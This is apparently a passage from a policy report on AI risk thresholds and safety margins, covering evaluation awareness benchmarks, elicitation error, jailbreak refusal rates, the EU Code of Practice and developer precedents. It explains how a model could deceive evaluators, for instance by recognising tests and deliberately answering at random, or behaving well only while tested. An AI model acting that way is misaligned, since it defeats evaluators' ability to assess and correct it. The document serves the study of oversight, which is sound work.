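Raman and colleagues treat deception of evaluators as an intolerable risk in its own right, because a model that hid its abilities could undermine every other threshold. They are highly confident that developers should not allow a model that can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators. Because methods for detecting deception directly aren't yet reliable, they also suggest a proxy, in which they have less confidence. Under this proxy, a model would pose an intolerable risk of deceiving its evaluators once it could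 tell testing from real use with at least 60% probability, unless there was strong evidence that it reliably behaves as its developers intend. The developer should then stop scaling the model up and regard many of its other test results as untrustworthy.

The 60% figure is 10 points above what a model would score on average by guessing at random between "test" and "deployment". But if 80% of the examples are tests, a model that always answers "test" will score 80% without recognising anything. The proposal therefore implicitly depends on an even split between the two kinds, which is the only case where every strategy that ignores the content scores 50% on average. The set also has to be large, because with only 20 examples, a model that guesses at random has about a one in four chance of getting at least 12 right.

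Raman and colleagues acknowledge a more serious weakness. A model could recognise every test and deliberately answer at random. It would keep scoring 50%, and its developer would conclude that it was unaware of being tested. A score of 50% is therefore only weak evidence that a model is unaware, although a score above 60% is still evidence of awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent measurements in *EvalDetectBench*. They asked 12 models which of 746 records were tests and which were real conversations. They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test looks more like a test to the model than a randomly chosen real conversation does. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families,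 the newest model scored highest.

AUROC is not the percentage of correct answers, so an analyst has to convert it before comparing it with the Berkeley limit. On a balanced set, a model with an AUROC of A can classify at least this share of examples correctly, if the analyst picks the best cut-off between "test" and "deployment":

1 − √((1 − A) ÷ 2).

This gives about 65% for 0.76 and about 77% for 0.89, so all 12 models exceed 60% on this reading. Some models had almost certainly passed 60% by 2025. Li and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark from that year, by Needham and colleagues, on which the best of nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where models act as agents. Those scores imply at least 71% and 84%.

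Counting a model's raw answers could give a lower figure, because models tend to answer "test" too often. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models answered "test" for about half of the real conversations. A model with that error rate would still be right more than 60% of the time on a balanced set if it recognised more than 70% of the tests. The three leading models answered "test" more than 83% of the time on a selection of benchmarks, so they probably exceed the 60% limit on raw answers too.

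The scores are uncertain for other reasons too. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble a company's actual traffic. The writing style of the model that produced a conversation also affected the scores, explaining about 11% of their variation on real conversations. Using a fixed set of questions instead of choosing questions for each model lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, so weak elicitation affects tests of evaluation awareness as well. Li and colleagues did not test whether the models answered honestly. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, but METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol.

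A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think of it unprompted or act on it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures unprompted awareness by searching a model's reasoning and answers for mentions of testing. Li and colleagues report that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with test awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. Test awareness can therefore affect what a model does, but nobody has shown how much it typically lowers scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

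More realistic tests may not stop models from recognizing that they are being tested. The AISI case study argues that some of this awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the risks in question arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the details.

### After the models have passed 60%

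Taken literally, the Berkeley proxy would make all 12 of those models an intolerable risk unless their developers had strong evidence of alignment. No developer appears to have adopted the rule or stopped scaling because of it. The 60% figure may have been too low. The proxy measures an ability that deception requires, and a model can have that ability without deceiving anyone. Raman and colleagues called the figure preliminary and advised regulators to rely mainly on the threshold's verbal description.

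The absence of a known disaster since then doesn't show that the limit was wrong. A model that successfully deceived evaluators would produce the same reassuring results as a harmless one. Similarly, METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less open misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. It found Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour.

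The exception for "strong evidence of alignment" is also hard to rely on. Much of that evidence comes from behavioural tests, and a model that detects a test could behave well only while it lasts. Developers can instead look inside the model for signs that it has detected a test, but outside researchers usually can't do this with closed models because they don't have the weights.

The 60% figure is still useful as a warning about how to read other results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that tests remain informative when models recognise them, but that evaluators must limit the claims they base on them. A high score still shows that a model has an ability, provided that it didn't cheat, but a low score shows only what the model did in the test. A developer that wants to claim the ability is absent needs other evidence. Most decisions to release a model depend on low scores, so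 this restriction affects the claims that developers most want to make. However, a limit that every tested model exceeds doesn't work as a signal to halt, because a regulator can't use it to decide which model to stop. The regulator would have to enforce it against all of them or openly replace it.

### Written tests and real conditions

Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on written questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities (METR, 2026). But in a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices given models of that generation were no more likely to complete the core laboratory work than novices without them.

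Over six weeks of the trial, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models came to think the models had helped less. A forecast based on what people expect from AI could therefore overestimate its practical value, as could one based on exam scores.

Comparisons with experts also need care. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study had 15 to 30 minutes for each benchmark question and could not consult colleagues. If a novice beats them with a model's help, the model is good at such questions, but the novice may still lack the skill that the experts use at work.

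The ratio of Zhang and colleagues' 4.16-fold gain on computer tasks to Hong and colleagues' 1.42-fold estimate for laboratory tasks wouldn't be a reliable correction for written tests, because the two studies used different tasks and participants and the laboratory estimate is uncertain. The gap between the two gains may also shrink as models get better at guiding practical work.

Tests on simulated networks can overstate how well a model would carry out a cyberattack on a real target. Anterola and colleagues caution that results on The Last Ones do not directly estimate success in real cybercrime. Each run starts from the same point of entry, so the test leaves out the difficulty of getting in. If a model finishes 60% of runs, but an attacker reaches that starting point only 20% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 12% of the time. Active defenders would probably lower that rate further,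 though no published measurement shows by how much.

A developer can't assume that errors in opposite directions cancel out. Weak elicitation may greatly understate a model's cyber ability, while written tests may greatly overstate the practical help it gives in biology. Correcting one estimate doesn't correct the other.

| Error | Direction | Measured size | Whether more testing reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
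| Weak elicitation | Understates ability | Cyber task length of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million; gains of 0.3 to 12 points on some other benchmarks | Yes, with larger budgets, better tools and more attempts |
| Improvement after the test | Understates later ability | No direct measurement | Partly, if evaluators repeat the tests, but they can't withdraw open weights |
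| Test at its ceiling | Understates gains | Depends on the baseline; at most 20 points from a baseline of 80 | Only with a harder test |
| Cheating or faulty questions | Either | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | Only if evaluators repair the tasks |
| Evaluation awareness | Either; deliberate underperformance understates ability | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 for recognising tests; effect on capability scores unknown | Not by repeating recognisable tests |
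| Written tests in place of laboratory work | Overstates practical help | 4.16-fold gain in accuracy on computer tasks, against an estimated 1.42-fold gain in laboratory success | Only with practical trials |
| Simulated networks without defenders | Overstates success against real targets | No direct measurement | Only with defended and more realistic networks |

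## Setting a margin of safety

Several of these errors make a model look less capable than it is. A developer that waits for a test to show the feared level of ability will therefore probably act after the model has exceeded that level. The usual remedy is to set a margin of safety by acting at a lower level, far enough below the feared one to allow for the likely errors.

### Why the Berkeley researchers would act early

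Raman and colleagues leave such a margin by placing their threshold at about the "substantial" level, or halfway to expert performance. They argue that risk estimates are uncertain, that tests often fail to reveal a model's full ability, and that the range and scale of AI risks keep growing. They would still allow a threshold to change as assessments become more rigorous and safeguards stronger.

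They reason the same way about other dangers. To guard against a model that copies itself, they would set the threshold several levels of ability earlier. They accept that a novice's access to knowledge about CBRN weapons might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of succeeding, for instance because the materials were out of reach. But nobody can reliably estimate that chance, so they set the threshold at access to the knowledge.

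The case for a margin of safety is strongest for open-weights models. Their margin has to cover everything users will do with the published weights for years, while a hosted model's margin only has to last until the next test. Raman and colleagues add that the computing power for fine-tuning is becoming cheaper, which lets more people strengthen a published model.

They would also set a firm threshold earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences take longer and cost more than software repairs. They seem right about the defences, but cyber capabilities have advanced quickly. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, and by August it could not rule out that another model had reached Critical. A company that tested only twice a year could have gone from one tier to the next with no warning in between.

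### Whether safeguards count

The Seoul wording, "unless adequately mitigated", lets a company count its safeguards when judging whether a risk is intolerable. Raman and colleagues argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because so few were reliable in early 2025. Both rules would often have led to the same decision in 2025, because a safeguard that any determined user can bypass is not adequate mitigation. Once safeguards begin to work, a rule that ignores them would keep blocking models that the Seoul wording allows.

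Raman and colleagues limited their claim to the time of writing, and there have been signs of progress since. OpenAI tested its models with prompts meant to trick them into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of these requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold.

However, an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would get through about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>). Real attempts are not independent, and the figure covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs separate misuse classifiers and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, so the true chance may be much lower. All of these results come from OpenAI's own tests.

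Some safeguards deserve more trust than others. Ziosi and colleagues describe how product-safety standards rank them, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions to users. Design comes first because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Refusals and filters are guards. Removing dangerous material from the training data is closer to safe design, since no prompt can draw out knowledge that a model lacks. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that this can work for complex scientific knowledge, although filtering the data is expensive and makes mistakes. It may be the only kind of safeguard worth counting for open-weights models, though users might train the knowledge back in.

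A sensible compromise is to ignore safeguards when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and to count them, at a discount, when deciding whether to release it. OpenAI already separates the two steps, and uses a dedicated safeguards report to help assess the residual risk. The discount can matter a lot, because if safeguards block 95% of harmful requests in testing but only 85% in real use, three times as many get through as the developer expected.

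### How large the margin should be

Suppose a regulator fears a gain of 50 percentage points in novices' scores. The evaluators think that better prompts and tools could have raised the measured gain by 8 points. The luck of who took part could have lowered it by 7. Improvements to the model, or to the software around it, could add another 10 points before the next test. The developer should then act at

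50 − 8 − 7 − 10 = 25 points.

The numbers are illustrative. They happen to give the same figure as the Berkeley rule but do not justify it. Nobody has measured allowances that would hold across tests.

The margin depends on how evaluators combine the allowances as well as on the size of each one. Weak elicitation and later progress both push the true figure above the measured one, so evaluators have to add the allowances for them. Independent random errors often partly cancel, so statisticians combine them by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. If differences in how strictly panels mark could also shift the result by 5 points, the two random allowances together come to √(7² + 5²), or about 8.6 points, rather than the 12 points that simple addition would give. The total margin would then be about 27 points, and the developer would act at about 23.

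Using the square root for all three original allowances would be a mistake. It gives √(8² + 7² + 10²), or about 14.6, which puts the line at about 35. A model with a measured gain of 35 points would just pass. If weak elicitation had understated the gain by 8 points and progress then added 10, the gain would reach 53 before the next test, even with a perfectly representative sample.

A developer can justify a smaller margin by measuring better. With the same spread of scores as in the earlier uplift examples, a 7-point allowance for sampling corresponds to about 63 people per group. Recruiting 250 per group would cut that allowance to about 3.5 points. Testing twice as often would cut the allowance for progress to 5 points, if progress is steady. With both changes, the developer could wait until the measured gain reached 33.5 points. Neither change reduces the allowance for weak elicitation,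 because reducing it requires better prompts, better tools and larger token budgets.

If every allowance in the example were twice as large, the margin would use up all 50 points and the developer would have to act on any gain. A line at zero would show only that the test was too weak to support a decision, so the developer would need a better test or a different kind of evidence.

A fixed allowance may also be too small for the most capable models. Small token budgets reduce scores most on the longest tasks, so tests may underestimate a model by more points as it approaches the dangerous level of capability. Evaluators could check this by retesting older models with newer methods and recording how far the original scores fell short. If five checks found shortfalls of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12 points, an allowance equal to the average, 6 points, would have been too small in two of the five cases.

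### Forms of margin

A lower line is the most direct form of margin, but there are others, and each protects against different errors.

| Form | When the developer acts | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower line | The result reaches a level set below the feared one | Any error included in the margin | Someone has to choose the size |
| Upper-bound rule | The upper end of the confidence interval reaches the limit | Sampling error | Ignores weak elicitation and later progress |
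| Scheduled retesting | Time or computing power has grown by a set amount | Progress between tests | Repeats any fault in the test |
| Early-warning test | The model passes an easier test | Having too little time to prepare | A new model may pass both tests at once |
| Reversed burden of proof | The developer cannot show that the model is below the line | Slow or inconclusive testing | Someone has to decide how much proof is enough |

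The less often a developer retests its models, the larger the margin it needs below the intolerable-risk threshold. Suppose scores rise by 10 points each time a developer quadruples the computing power used in training. A developer that retests at every quadrupling needs a margin of 10 points. One that waits for a sixteenfold increase, which is two quadruplings, needs 20. The margin also depends on the time between tests, because users can improve a finished model without further training by its developer.

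Early-warning tests are meant to give developers time to prepare before a model reaches a critical capability level, and Google used one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model passed Google's alert threshold on cyberattack tasks but did not reach its critical capability level. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place. Newman and colleagues object that Google alone chose the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it. They also want response plans to include refusing to release a model, because safeguards may not be ready in time.

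An easier test gives little warning if ability rises in jumps, as it did on AISI's hardest cyber range. A developer that relied on a single easier test could have seen models start passing that test and completing the range at the same time.

### What the EU Code and company frameworks require

The European Union has made safety margins part of its rules for the most advanced models. Providers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) as a way of complying with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Commission describes as a small number of companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

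A company that signs must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what its models can do, and at least one tier must lie above the model's current level. It must then apply a safety margin when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to be "appropriate" and take into account three sources of uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment;
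- limits of the assessment, such as weak elicitation or the poor record of similar assessments in the past;
- failures of safeguards, which users may get around, switch off or subvert.

This list is close to the one in the worked example, but adds safeguards. The European Commission does not specify how large the allowances should be or how to combine them, so two companies could comply with very different margins. But a company must explain its margin in a report to the EU's AI Office before it puts the model on the market. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when evaluators have brought out its full ability. The AI Office can therefore ask why an allowance is 2 points and not 8, which outsiders cannot do when a company only calls the remaining risk low.

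The Code also requires two other forms of margin. Companies must run lighter tests at set points during a model's life, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development or number of users. For each type of risk with tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. If a model is acceptable now but likely to become unacceptable soon, they must take measures before they proceed. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code explains that signatories recognise the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

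Company practice has been less thorough. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that developers often left out the safety margins that regulatory documents require. Their frameworks contain partial substitutes. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level and runs early-warning tests, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some fields. OpenAI's two tiers can work as a margin because a model triggers safeguards at High, before anyone thinks it is Critical. Anthropic's current policy calls for a "compelling argument", which puts the burden of proof on the company, but it doesn't specify how much allowance the argument should make for error.

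### Precedents from engineering and toxicology

Engineers have long used such margins. They design a structure to bear more than the greatest load they expect, and call the ratio between the two the safety factor. For large passenger aircraft, the usual factor is 1.5, so if the heaviest load expected in service is 100 tonnes, the structure must withstand 150. The factor is fairly small because extra weight burns more fuel, and because manufacturers know their materials well and can load a test wing until it breaks.

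Toxicologists have less direct evidence and use a much larger margin. They traditionally take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, then by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. A daily dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in animals becomes a human limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. Multiplying the two factors assumes that both errors could understate the risk at once, much as adding one-sided allowances does in AI.

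The hundredfold factor began in the 1950s as a rule of thumb. Toxicologists later split each factor of 10 into parts, so that good data on a particular chemical could replace the default. AI regulators could similarly set default allowances for elicitation and progress, and let developers replace them with measurements.

The safety factors themselves do not transfer to AI. Half a dose contains half as much of a substance, but a score of 25 does not mean half the danger of a score of 50. Dividing a feared gain of 50 points by 100 would set the threshold at half a point, which is far too small for any affordable trial to detect. Toxicologists also begin with an experiment on the harm itself, while AI evaluators can only measure proxies for it. After a model is evaluated, users improve it and attackers adapt, so an AI margin may shrink over time in a way that a sound structural margin doesn't.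 This makes regular retesting more important.

### Acting before the proof is in

In three prominent cases a developer applied the rules for a dangerous tier before it had shown that a model belonged there.

Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model crossed its CBRN threshold. It had not established that the model did cross it. Newman and colleagues mention defences against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals on many subjects. The release went ahead with little delay for users, and the protections were in place while the question remained open. Anthropic still had no confident answer several models later, with Claude Opus 4.7.

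OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and applied that tier's safeguards, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in June 2025, about a month before the release, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and more security controls as its models approached the threshold.

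With Astra, caution affected development as well as release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that the model might be Critical in cyber, based on tests from the previous few days. It paused work that did not meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and testing. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

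OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. If it had waited for confirmation, its staff would have worked on a Critical model under weaker controls for most of that time. The designation explains only part of the slowdown. OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in some training to the Hugging Face breach, and it restarted its largest paused run on 28 August, four days before the confirmation.

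OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. This gave some defenders a head start, but organisations outside the group had little time to prepare.

Astra also shows the limits of a reversed burden of proof. Reversing the burden saved the time OpenAI would have spent confirming the result, but the model may already have been Critical on 7 August. A lower threshold could have triggered the same controls on an earlier, weaker version. The two forms of margin work best together, because a lower threshold prompts action before a model reaches the feared level and a reversed burden prevents delay when the evidence is unclear.

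No developer can prove beyond all doubt that a model lacks an ability, so a rule that requires complete proof would block every model. A workable rule has to specify what evidence is enough, such as the model failing a set of tests with a stated token budget and allowance for error. Raman and colleagues favour safety cases and think they would encourage staged release. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety when the risks are hard to model. A margin is still useful for a model with a safety case, because the evidence in the case contains the same kinds of error.

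### Objections to acting early

The burden of acting early falls mostly on people who mean no harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards may mistake legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, for misuse and block it. Such mistakes can easily outnumber correct detections. Suppose 100 of every million tasks are malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of those but also 1% of the legitimate ones. It would block 90 malicious tasks and almost 10,000 legitimate ones.

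Defenders of a margin can reply that a developer can act early without banning a model. It can restrict the most dangerous abilities to vetted users, let people appeal blocked requests and loosen the filters as evidence comes in. These measures reduce the harm from delay but don't eliminate it, since a hospital that waits a month for a tool that finds flaws in its software is exposed for that month. The margin should therefore be largest where a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible, and smaller where a developer can quickly undo it.

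The size of any margin is partly arbitrary, as the hundredfold factor was, but leaving out a margin sets every allowance at zero, even though evaluators know that some of the errors exist. If the allowances are published, a critic can cite a study to argue that the figure for elicitation should be 4 points instead of 8. Who chooses the allowances is a greater concern, because a developer that wants to release a model can pick small ones. In a survey cited by Raman and colleagues, between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

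A third complaint is that cautious people count the same error twice. In the worked example, the line at 25 points already includes 7 points for sampling error. If the regulator also required the upper end of the confidence interval to be below 25, the measured gain would have to be below 18. Similarly, evaluators who have already fine-tuned a model and given it every useful tool should subtract less for weak elicitation. Counting errors twice could block models that are well below the feared level. Keeping a single list of allowances, with each error entered once, would prevent this.

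Every new model may also cross a low threshold, as has probably happened with the 60% proxy for evaluation awareness. This can still justify a standard set of safeguards for all of them, just as every car needs brakes. The Code's requirement of at least one unreached tier helps because there is always a higher threshold to watch. Regulators should keep the old tier's requirements when they add a new tier, or the margin will move up as models become more capable.

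Finally, a low threshold could discourage careful measurement, which is why Raman and colleagues would not halt a model over every detectable gain. The sizing method gives developers a reason to measure carefully, because a developer that runs a larger trial can use a smaller allowance for sampling error. A developer that runs no trial should not benefit from its ignorance, and under a reversed burden of proof it would have to apply the safeguards for the higher tier.
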